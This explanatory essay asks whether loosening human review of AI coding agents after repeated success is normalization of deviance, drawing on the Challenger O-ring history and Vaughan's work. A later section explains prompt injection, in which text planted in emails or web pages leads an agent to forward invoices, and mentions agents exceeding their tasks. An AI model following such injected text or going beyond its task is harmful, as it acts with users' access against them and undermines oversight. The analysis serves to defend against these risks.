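# Is giving AI more autonomy after repeated success a normalization of deviance or a warranted growth in trust?

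## What is the disagreement about?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands and looking things up, over many steps without a person prompting each one. Many organizations supervise an agent closely at first, then let it do more and check less of its work when the work goes well. Some writers call this loosening a "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for a process in which people repeatedly reinterpret signals of danger as acceptable, as NASA did with damage to the O-ring seals of its booster rockets before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Other writers see the loosening as ordinary learning from experience, the kind that lets a manager supervise a new colleague less closely over time.

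The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the phrase "normalization of deviance" to companies that sell and use AI systems, in an essay shared by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Willison later applied it to his own habits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the laboratories that build the models.

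### A team and its coding agent

Picture a software team that brings in a coding agent. The team is imaginary, and it goes through four steps:

1. Suggestion: the agent proposes changes to the code, and a programmer copies in whatever looks useful.
2. Approval: the agent makes the changes itself, and a programmer reads and approves each one before it joins the team's shared code (programmers call this joining a merge).
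3. Sampling: the agent merges its own changes, and a programmer reads some of them, perhaps one in ten.
4. Unreviewed deployment: the agent merges its changes and releases them to customers, and nobody reads them as a matter of routine.

Before each move, months pass without an outage, lost data, or a complaint that anyone traces to the agent. Then someone remarks that the reviews haven't turned up anything serious for a while, and the team goes on to the next step.

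Early in 2026 StrongDM, a company that makes security software, described a real example of the last step, a way of working in which nobody writes or reads any code. Willison called this "clear insanity" in an interview, and added that it deserved close attention because a security company was doing it.

At every step, the team is delegating, which means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person otherwise would. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) distinguishes assistive systems, which support a person who still carries out the action, from agentic systems, which act on the person's behalf. The team crosses that line when it moves from suggestion to approval. After that, the agent does the same kind of programming, but the team also lets it decide whether a change is good enough to ship.

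That decision normally rests on checks. A check is any review of the agent's action, by a person or a program, before or after the action takes effect. Automated tests and alarms that go off when a new release slows the website down are both checks, so a team at the last step may still have many checks.

Suppose someone asks the agent to correct a date format, and it does so but also rewrites the login page. This is an anomaly, a result that departs from what the design or the task led people to expect, even if the new login page works perfectly. If the agent deletes a database table that a colleague happened to have copied that morning, the team has had a near miss, an event that did no harm but easily could have. A clean run is a task that the agent completed and that a person or a tool checked and found free of anomalies. A change that nobody and nothing reviewed is not a clean run, even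 if it goes into service without apparent trouble, so "months without trouble" can mean hundreds of clean runs or hardly any.

The team may also have had a rule that predates the agent, for example that a second programmer reads every change to the payment code. Such a rule is a standard, because people set it before the practice it governs and the practice can meet or breach it. A baseline is anything one compares a practice with, even last year's habit. A critic who calls the team deviant may mean that it departed from a standard or only from a baseline, and the charge is much more serious if the team breached a standard.

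### Two readings of the same history

On one reading, the team acted competently. During the suggestion and approval months, its programmers read everything the agent produced and could reject any of it. By the time they moved to sampling, they had seen a great many changes and knew which sorts the agent got wrong. Reading takes hours that could go into better tests, and a reader who has found nothing for weeks stops reading closely anyway. Willison holds that looking over every line has "never been the most effective way" to validate a change. He also compares his agent to another team in a large company. When that team hands over a service that resizes images, he reads the documentation, tries the service on a few images, and looks at its code only if something goes wrong, which few engineers would call reckless. Keeping every check regardless of its results would also ignore what the team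 had learned from them.

On the other reading, the team removed its checks one at a time and took the lack of reported problems as proof that the agent was safe. The good results of the approval months came from an agent and a reviewer working together, but the team credited them to the agent. Customers never saw what the reviewer refused, so their experience in those months is poor evidence about how the agent would do without a reviewer. Each step looked small because the team compared it with the one before, but the team would have rejected unreviewed deployment if someone had proposed it in the first month. Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to notice an anomaly, so trouble-free months become more likely as people look less. And nobody wrote down what result would make the team restore a check.

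This second reading is a charge of erosion, a reduction in checks that the available evidence does not justify. Erosion is a less serious charge than normalization of deviance. A busy team can let its checks lapse even if no warning has ever come up, whereas Vaughan's term applies only when people saw signs of danger and came to regard them as acceptable. The case would be much closer to what she described if the agent's stray edits to the login page became a running joke in the team, and later something nobody bothered to mention.

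### What the direction of change leaves open

The same sequence of events can fit either a normalization of deviance or a warranted growth in trust. Suppose two teams go from having an AI suggest changes to letting it deploy them without review, on the same dates. The first team counted defects per hundred changes at every step, decided beforehand what count would let it proceed and what count would send it back, kept the payment code under full review, and practised undoing a bad release until it could do so in minutes. The second team reviewed less because it got busy. The share of changes that a person reads would look the same for both teams. Later outcomes don't reliably separate them either, since the careful team may have an outage next week and the careless one may go years without one.

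Such a chart also doesn't show where the remaining checks are. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that practitioners increasingly debate whether a human needs to read every change an agent makes, and that some want human review only for high-risk changes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one version of this in practice, in which a single operator delegated writing the software and much of its technical review to agents and gave up continuous line-by-line inspection. The operator still decided what entered production and what the agents would keep as lasting project knowledge, and kept production data out of their reach. Human reading of changes fell steeply, but the operator kept the same control over consequential ones. This is one case, and the arrangement had a drawback, because the operator now had to judge how far to believe the reviewing agents.

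Oversight can also weaken while a team stays at the approval step on the chart. Google Cloud reports that developers on one of its teams started clicking "Approve" reflexively when they faced a constant stream of small approval requests. Although a person still signs off on every action, this team may well be checking less than one that carefully reads one change in ten.

People who respond to evidence should sometimes restore a check, so a restored check may be better evidence of their judgment than a removed one. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that is meant to adjust oversight in both directions. It learns from a developer's decisions over many sessions, interrupts less on work where it has earned trust, and submits to tighter oversight on unfamiliar work. Users also adjust in both directions without a special tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and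 colleagues, 2026) cites usage records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often and also interrupted it more often. These users would look increasingly careless or increasingly vigilant depending on which of the two was counted. But a team that never restores a check isn't necessarily careless, since an agent that does well on unchanging work gives the team no reason to restore one.

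Whether the team normalized deviance or had good reason to extend its trust depends on what evidence it had when it dropped each check, which tasks that evidence covered, and what stayed in place afterwards.

### Reliance, trust, and trust to do what

The word "trust" blurs the argument further, because people use it both for what somebody does and for what somebody believes. A person relies on an AI system when they act on its work without redoing it, whatever they think of the system, whereas trust is an attitude. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) gives the usual definition from research on automation, in which trusting an agent means believing that it will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

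A person can easily have trust without reliance, or reliance without trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. A programmer with forty changes to approve before a Friday release can be in this position. Conversely, a programmer who trusts the agent completely may still read every change because a customer's contract requires it. The team's move from approval to sampling therefore shows that its reliance has grown, but not whether its trust has grown or whether that trust is warranted.

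The disagreement is also about what the AI is being trusted to do. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that general trust in AI is of little help here, and examines instead when it is warranted to trust an AI system to do a particular thing. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) hold that all human trust in AI is contractual, meaning that a person believes the system will keep to a specific commitment, and that any discussion of trust has to state that commitment. The commitment also includes the context. They give the example of a model that sorts medical samples, which can do very well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features, though its job looks the same in both cases.

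The software team's statement "We trust the agent" is therefore incomplete. The team may trust the agent to write code that passes the tests, to change only what it was asked to change, or to leave customer data alone. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked separately about reviewing the agent's code and approving the actions it takes along the way, such as running commands and reading files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The answers were self-reported, and the sample, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, was not meant to represent the profession. Still, the gap between how these developers review code and how they review actions is large. It matters because a command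 can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Trust can also be right by accident. *Who to Trust, How and Why* counts trust as calibrated, or warranted, when it accurately reflects how trustworthy the technology is. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also requires that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. A team that trusts its agent because of an impressive sales demonstration may happen to trust it exactly the right amount, but that trust would meet only the first definition. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a reduction in checks. Under it, warranted trust is trust in a system to do a stated thing, based on evidence that it does that thing.

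Willison sees both warranted trust and normalization of deviance in his own use of coding agents. He writes that he no longer reviews every line they produce, even for software in production use. Part of his trust is specific to simple, well-understood tasks, such as building a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the result. He is sure Claude Code will get these right because he has seen it do so many times. But he feels guilty about the unread code, and notes that Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no professional reputation to lose. He worries that each unmonitored success makes him more likely to trust the agent "at the wrong moment in the future", meaning on a task that the earlier successes did not cover.

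### How much code AI systems now write

The disagreement matters more as people delegate more work to AI. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

The large AI companies report more striking numbers about themselves. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before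 February 2025.

Both companies sell the systems whose use they are reporting, and no outside body audited the figures. The figures also measure different things, since Anthropic counts lines merged to production while Pichai refers only to "all new code". More important here, they measure who writes the code, not how well anyone checks it. Pichai said in 2024 that engineers review and accept the code, according to TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google is AI-generated*, and in 2026 that engineers approve it. But an engineer can approve code after an hour's reading or a glance. A company could reach 75% while its programmers still read and approve every line, or after many of them have stopped doing so.

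Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers had kept spending the same time on review, each line would now get about an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it has added an automated reviewer, also Claude, that reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer over its past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated check evidently adds something to human review. But the result doesn't show how many bugs would get through if the tool replaced human reviewers, which a team moving from approving every change to checking a sample would need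 to know.

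## What did "deviance" mean at NASA, and was a standard breached?

Vaughan found that NASA's people had followed their rules, although "normalization of deviance" sounds like getting used to breaking them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines the term in roughly that way, with safety protocols as the norms that NASA departed from. Only the history of the O-rings shows what NASA's people departed from and whether it counts as a standard.

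### What the joint was supposed to do

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel cases full of fuel, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint behind a layer of heat-resistant putty. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had adapted the design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one O-ring per joint, and added a second as a backup. Its engineers expected the joint to close more tightly as the pressure rose at ignition. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

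The first expectation proved wrong in 1977, before any shuttle had flown. Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of together. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much and scheduled no further tests to settle the question. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, were alarmed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. In the first, in January 1978, he wrote that there was "no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards". In the second, a year later, he objected that the widening gap made the seal work in a way that "violates industry and government O-ring application practices". The Commission found no reply to either.

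NASA later adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tighten the joint, and in 1980 it judged the boosters fit to fly. It classed the joint as "1R", meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but the part had a backup. Yet according to the official entry for the joint, nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure.

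### Damage that became expected

The second expectation failed on the second flight, in November 1981. When technicians took the recovered boosters apart, they found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring, the ring meant to seal the joint, to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the worst erosion ever found on a primary ring in a "field joint" (a joint between cases). Even so, nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in the system that tracked other anomalies.

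Thiokol traced the damage to small holes in the putty, which focused a jet of hot gas on one spot of the ring. Its engineers calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Those two numbers became the safety margin, and the Commission describes them as the basis on which NASA kept approving flights. Engineers who had begun by asking why gas was reaching the ring could now ask whether the damage was within the limit.

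Marshall's management came to accept what Ray had argued since 1977, that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. In December 1982 it changed the joint's class from 1R to 1, which meant the joint had no reliable backup. This conflicted with a written 1977 requirement that most shuttle systems be "fail-safe", meaning that a mission could still end safely after a failure. NASA headquarters waived the requirement for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before a launch. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Several managers still believed that the backup would work except in the worst case.

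In February 1984 a flight came back with erosion on both boosters. In its problem report, Marshall called for no remedial action, cited the two numbers, and concluded that the damage was no constraint on future launches. The top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". NASA also asked for a formal review of the seals, and Thiokol delivered its final answer in August 1985, after eight more flights.

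Part of the damage came from a leak test in which technicians forced air between each pair of rings, blowing holes in the putty. When NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Both organizations knew that the higher pressure could cause erosion, but they accepted it because, at lower pressures, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing at all.

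In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past primary rings on both boosters, and for the first time heat also reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might show the same thing, but concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". The top-level review two weeks later included only a single reference to the problem, with no mention of temperature. Officials were told that the erosion was acceptable partly because of "redundancy", which, according to the 1982 reclassification, could not be relied on in this joint.

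Then, in June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of the ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the problem and then waived it before every later flight. He reasoned that the putty had masked a bad ring because technicians had tested that joint at the lower pressure, and that testing at the higher pressure would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that if the analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

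Thiokol had also tested how rubber rings behave in the cold. At 100 degrees, a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75 degrees, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees, it still had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was far colder than for any earlier launch. In an emergency teleconference, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees. NASA managers challenged their charts, which contained errors. Thiokol's managers left the line, overruled their engineers, and came back recommending launch. Challenger took off with its joints at 31 degrees. The Presidential Commission found that the seals in a field joint of the right booster failed. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

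### The cycle in the record

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence of decisions that repeated launch after launch. She does not name each step there, but the usual list runs as follows:

1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger.
2. An official act acknowledges that the risk has gone up.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. An official act accepts the risk.
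5. The shuttle flies.

She writes that anomalies "first were identified as signals of potential danger", and that engineers redefined them as an acceptable risk only after analysis. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) also describes each anomaly as starting out as "an escalated risk", a step that popular retellings tend to leave out. The people in her account looked at the damage, recorded it as a problem and worked on it, and that work gave them the reason to carry on.

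The February 1984 flight went through all five steps. Technicians found charred rings, Thiokol filed a problem report, engineers compared the erosion with their calculated maximum, the top-level review accepted similar erosion on future flights, and the next shuttle flew in April.

Each pass through the cycle also changed the starting point of the next. Vaughan writes that the first acceptance set "a quantitative engineering standard", which a successful mission then turned into a precedent. In 1981 any burning of a ring was a surprise. By 1984 the paperwork listed burns shallower than 0.090 inches as expected, and engineers compared new damage with that number instead of the original expectation of no damage, which was still on file. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of a second shuttle, likened the engineers' experience base to an elastic waistband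 that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

The Commission also reported that NASA and Thiokol responded to each confirmation of damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. Its explanation of why they did so differs from Vaughan's.

### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan's explanation starts with the evidence of damage, which reached engineers as mixed, weak and routine signals. Some signals were mixed because flights without damage followed flights with it. After the erosion of November 1981, field joints came back clean from every flight until February 1984, except one whose boosters sank. After the damage of January 1985, they came back clean from six flights in a row. Other signals were weak because they seemed to depend on conditions that would not recur. Thiokol attributed the January damage to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made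 a repeat look unlikely. Others became routine. Once nearly every flight burned a nozzle ring, engineers expected the damage and learned nothing new from another burned ring.

Vaughan also writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that those that occurred looked random. The Commission's table of damage supports this only in part. Field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, showed damage or signs of heat on 7 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Including nozzle joints raises the total to 14 of 23, and 12 of the last 15. So the engineers had mixed evidence about the field joints, but they saw problems in the boosters as a whole fairly regularly.

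No one put the temperature record together before the teleconference. All four flights with joints colder than 66 degrees had damaged rings, compared with 10 of the 19 warmer ones. Vaughan reports that two Commission investigators, neither an engineer, did a trend analysis after the accident, and she calls the result conclusive. The counts alone are too small to be conclusive, but with the test on cold rubber they would have been a strong reason to wait.

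The second part of Vaughan's explanation is production pressure, which she thinks worked more subtly than a boss demanding a launch. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself through frequent flights and commercial cargo. She argues that engineers already came from a profession that expects to trade safety against cost and schedule. The boosters' chief engineer told her that, because a redesign costs money and time, one needed to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". Anyone who wanted to stop therefore had to prove danger to people who could point to the last flight as a reason to continue. A manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. A parachute failure meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded rings had no serious economic consequences.

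Despite pressure of this kind, NASA always halted flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, as Vaughan notes in *System Effects*. She gives a cracked fuel duct to the main engine as an example. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds wiring faults and cracked parts in a fuel-line support, for which NASA sometimes stopped flying for months. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. An organization can therefore act quickly on the dangers it recognizes and still normalize another, so past halts do not disprove a charge of normalization.

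The last part is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem even when nobody is concealing it. Before each launch, a four-tier Flight Readiness Review examined the engineers' risk assessments. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, according to Vaughan, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the ambiguity was gone. The reviewers could challenge only what the people closest to the boosters showed them. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and its outside safety panel visited infrequently.

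Testimony to the Commission supports this. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on a design change. John Young, head of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal". Vaughan's claim that everyone knew about the recurring damage is compatible with this testimony only if people could know about the damage without knowing how bad it was, which is roughly her point.

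### From misconduct to mistake

In 1986 Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and the Commission's main volume seemed to describe one, with schedule pressure, suppressed warnings and broken rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared the three most controversial of the supposed violations with NASA's written procedures and found that all three had followed the rules. She gave up her hypothesis of misconduct and began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 on, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages.

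When Mulloy testified that he had waived the launch constraint, members of the Commission thought he meant that he had ignored it. At NASA, Vaughan explains, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, and a constraint existed to make sure that review took place. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, similarly misread the phrase "acceptable risk" as a sign that NASA was playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the phrase on charts for other shuttle parts too, and then found the 1981 procedure that required it. Engineers had to decide before every launch whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable, so the phrase showed that they had followed the procedure.

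She blames the Commission's errors on haste and hindsight, citing the organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken on hindsight. The Commission had three months. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. She concludes, "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster."

### How well the revision holds up

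*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Presidential Commission's contrary view as a finding that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission itself called the decision to launch flawed and emphasized information that had not reached the people who made it, including the recent history of the O-rings and the continuing opposition of Thiokol's engineers. The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters because Vaughan's concept doesn't describe managers who knew the joint was likely to fail and gambled on launching anyway. If they only should have known, her account explains how they missed the danger.

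Most of her corrections are sound, but a few pieces of the record are hard to reconcile with them. She is right that Ray rejected only the option of changing nothing in his 1977 memo, and that he later worked on the changes. But in his 1979 memo he called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable". NASA's engineers had objected strongly long before any O-ring burned in flight.

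The launch constraint is also less clear-cut than Vaughan suggests. Under a 1980 Marshall letter that the Commission quotes, an open problem of this kind remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. In his reviews, Mulloy asked whether new damage stayed within past experience, which is an easier test to meet. The Commission also found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that this one apparently never reached that level. Vaughan maintains that no rules were violated, which conflicts with the Commission's finding on this reporting rule at least. Her claim is safer when applied to the decisions to fly than to all the related paperwork.

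The sociologist Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds the book mostly persuasive but thinks Vaughan reads too much into rule-following. He writes that her argument that there was no wrongdoing often comes down to insisting that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". People can follow a procedure to the letter and use it as cover, though he concedes that there is no clear evidence of anyone doing so. He also thinks she had relatively little access to what went on at Thiokol. Its engineers had no hard data to support their recommendation against launching, which was extremely unusual, and this suggests to him that they may have been more concerned in private than the formal record shows.

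A memo that Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly wrote on 31 July 1985 gives this worry some support. Vaughan treats his warning of "catastrophe" as bureaucratic vocabulary, since NASA put the boosters in the same official category of failure as more than 700 other parts. But the Commission also quotes passages that don't sound bureaucratic. Boisjoly wrote that if the April damage recurred in a field joint, the joint's success or failure would be "a jump ball", and he described his "honest and very real fear". The memo also fits Vaughan's history, because Boisjoly wrote that everyone had "mistakenly accepted" the position of flying without fear of failure until the April flight changed it. By the summer of 1985, at least one engineer had stopped treating the damage as normal, but the organization continued to do so for another six months.

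Boisjoly was also the only one of Vaughan's interviewees to object to her manuscript. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' silence is weaker evidence for her account than it might seem, since she found a mistake where a presidential commission had found a failure of duty, which was kinder to most of them. Boisjoly's complaint is partly fair, because he had argued against the launch and lost to people who could have decided otherwise. Explaining why a choice seemed reasonable to those who made it doesn't settle whether they should answer for it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which adopted much of Vaughan's analysis, insisted that individuals remain accountable.

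### Which baseline the concept needs

Whether NASA's conduct was deviant depends on what one compares it with, and one baseline is the written rule. The joint did not meet the fail-safe requirement, but officials used an authorized procedure to sign a document accepting this. Vaughan counts that as compliance. Her argument loses little even if the Commission is right about the unreported constraint, because NASA had begun accepting O-ring damage years before there was any constraint to report.

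A second baseline is the design expectation that hot gas would not reach the rings. The shuttle departed from it in November 1981 and on most later flights. Engineers first saw this departure as a danger and then came to accept it, which is the pattern that "normalization of deviance" describes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board goes further and calls any such damage "a violation of design specifications", which would make the expectation a standard in its own right. Either way, engineers had set the expectation before the first flight, so each flight could be judged against it.

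The third baseline is the later judgment of outsiders. Vaughan says that NASA's actions were deviant in the eyes of outsiders and, after the accident, in the eyes of the people who had made the decisions. This judgment gives the word "deviance" its moral force. But if the concept depended on that judgment, nobody could apply the concept until after an accident, and Vaughan clearly thought that people could have recognized the pattern in time. Someone comparing the 1981 damage with the original design could have seen the first step of the process without knowing how it would end.

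An unexpected result isn't enough to count as deviance either. The shuttle was an experimental machine that came back with surprises on every flight, and engineers rightly learned that some of them were harmless. The O-ring damage was different because people accepted a sign of danger without understanding it. As Vaughan puts it, they understood that the boosters were working but not why. They then accepted each safe return in place of the missing explanation.

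Vaughan sometimes uses the term much more loosely. At the end of *Theorizing disaster* she suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change", and her examples include the passing of Victorian attitudes to sex. In that sense almost any new practice normalizes deviance. The term is a criticism only in the narrower sense she drew from the O-rings, and applying it that way requires knowing what the people involved had expected before they started making exceptions.

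## What standard could AI delegation be departing from?

NASA had a booster design on file under which hot gas would never touch the O-rings, so anyone could compare a burned ring with it. A software team that lets an agent merge its own changes may have nothing like that. It will have several rules that look relevant, some from legislators, some from security specialists, and some that grew up without an author. To tell whether the team departed from a standard or only from last year's routine, one can put three questions to each rule:

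1. Did it exist before the practice? People can write a good rule afterwards, but nobody was breaking it in the meantime.
2. Is it specific enough to breach? Somebody has to be able to describe conduct that would break it. Hardly any conduct clearly breaks a rule to "use AI responsibly".
3. Who may change it? If the people doing the work can rewrite the rule whenever it gets in their way, an outsider can't tell a revision from a breach. A waiver at NASA at least took a signature and an engineering review.

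It also matters whether a rule governs the agent or its operators. At NASA, the shuttle's booster joint departed from its design, and then people accepted the departure. With AI, an agent can exceed its instructions or its operators can drop a check, and either can happen without the other.

### A legal duty that has not started

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

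The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically on its output. The law calls this tendency automation bias.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The date for regulated products is now 2 August 2028. So a company that screens applicants with AI in October 2026 and stops reading the rejections does not breach Article 14, although data-protection law may already restrict this practice.

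Even after the duty starts, breaches of most of its requirements will be hard to establish. The article is concrete only about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. An inspector could establish a breach of that rule from a single case. Elsewhere, the article requires overseers to have their abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't state how many decisions anyone must review.

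Huang's student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) adds that the article never specifies the level at which oversight must operate. In Huang's example, a person can approve forty-seven commands one by one without seeing where they lead together. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions how a court would enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias, and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of that bias.

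The duty is a better standard in one respect, because only the EU's legislators can change it, and they moved its dates in public. But it ordinarily doesn't apply to a team whose agent edits a web shop's code, so a critic of that team needs a different rule.

### The security rule behind Rehberger's charge

Computer security has two rules that are decades older than language models. One is least privilege, which means giving a program or a person only the access that the task requires. An agent that runs under a programmer's own account can reach everything the programmer can, which is usually far more than it needs to correct a date format. A team that sets its agent up this way breaks the rule before the agent has any record, even if somebody reads every change. A good record doesn't fix this, because the access a task requires doesn't depend on how well earlier tasks went.

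The other rule is to distrust outside input. If a website passes the text in its "name" box straight to its database, a visitor can type a database command there and the database may run it. Programmers therefore check anything that comes from outside before their program acts on it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, applies the rule to the output of language models. According to Auth0, which sells login software, OWASP considers it a critical vulnerability for an application to pass a model's output to another component without properly validating it.

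The main reason to distrust a model's output in this way is an attack called prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages or emails will eventually read text from an attacker, which can contain instructions, such as to forward the last ten invoices. The model receives its user's instructions and the attacker's as the same kind of text, and may follow either. If it follows the attacker's, the agent carries them out with the user's access.

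Johann Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the December 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, bases its charge on this rule. Rehberger claims that a model will not consistently follow instructions, stay aligned or keep its context intact, especially when an attacker is involved, so its output is untrusted in the security sense. Companies nevertheless treat that output as reliable and safe, and they let more and more systems take consequential actions based on it. This usually goes well, and over time the vendors and the organizations that use their products lower their guard, or skip human oversight entirely, because "it worked last time". They end up confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

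Rehberger's argument for a breach is the best grounded because the rule he cites predates the agents. The rule is also specific enough to test, for example by sending an agent an email with a hidden instruction and watching what it does. Vendors can't repeal it, since it rests on how attacks work rather than on a committee's decision. But nobody enforces it unless a contract or a company's security policy includes it.

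The rule forbids a program to act on unvalidated output, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. A vendor can also confine the agent to an isolated environment with no secrets or internet access, where bad output can do little harm. So a vendor that drops human approval has breached the rule only if it has no other safeguard to keep an attacker's text from causing a consequential action.

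The other limit is that Rehberger's description only partly matches Vaughan's term. "It worked last time" describes people who have seen nothing wrong, whereas NASA's engineers saw burned O-rings and explained them. The match would be closer if a vendor received a working demonstration of an attack, acknowledged the security problem, then filed it as a known limitation and shipped the next version with more access.

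Willison endorses Rehberger's essay. When he wrote, no prompt injection had yet caused a headline-grabbing economic loss, and he asks whether anyone will care until one does. He explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. This popular meaning is enough for Rehberger, who alleges a breach.

Willison later gave the best reply when he compared a coding agent to another team whose code he doesn't read. Programmers have always depended on software they never inspected, judging it by other evidence, so a programmer who stops inspecting some code has broken no general rule of the trade. Willison would rather know that somebody had used a program every day for two weeks than see thorough tests and documentation, which an agent can now produce in half an hour. He also wouldn't want a customer database unless at least two other very large companies had used it successfully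 for six months.

This is a good defence of relying on unread code when the code is simple, but it doesn't address Rehberger's concern, which is what agents do while they run. An image-resizing service isn't supposed to follow a request written inside a picture and has no general ability to do so, but an agent that reads the same picture might. Two weeks of use by well-meaning people doesn't show how the agent responds to someone trying to misdirect it.

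### Warnings and permission prompts

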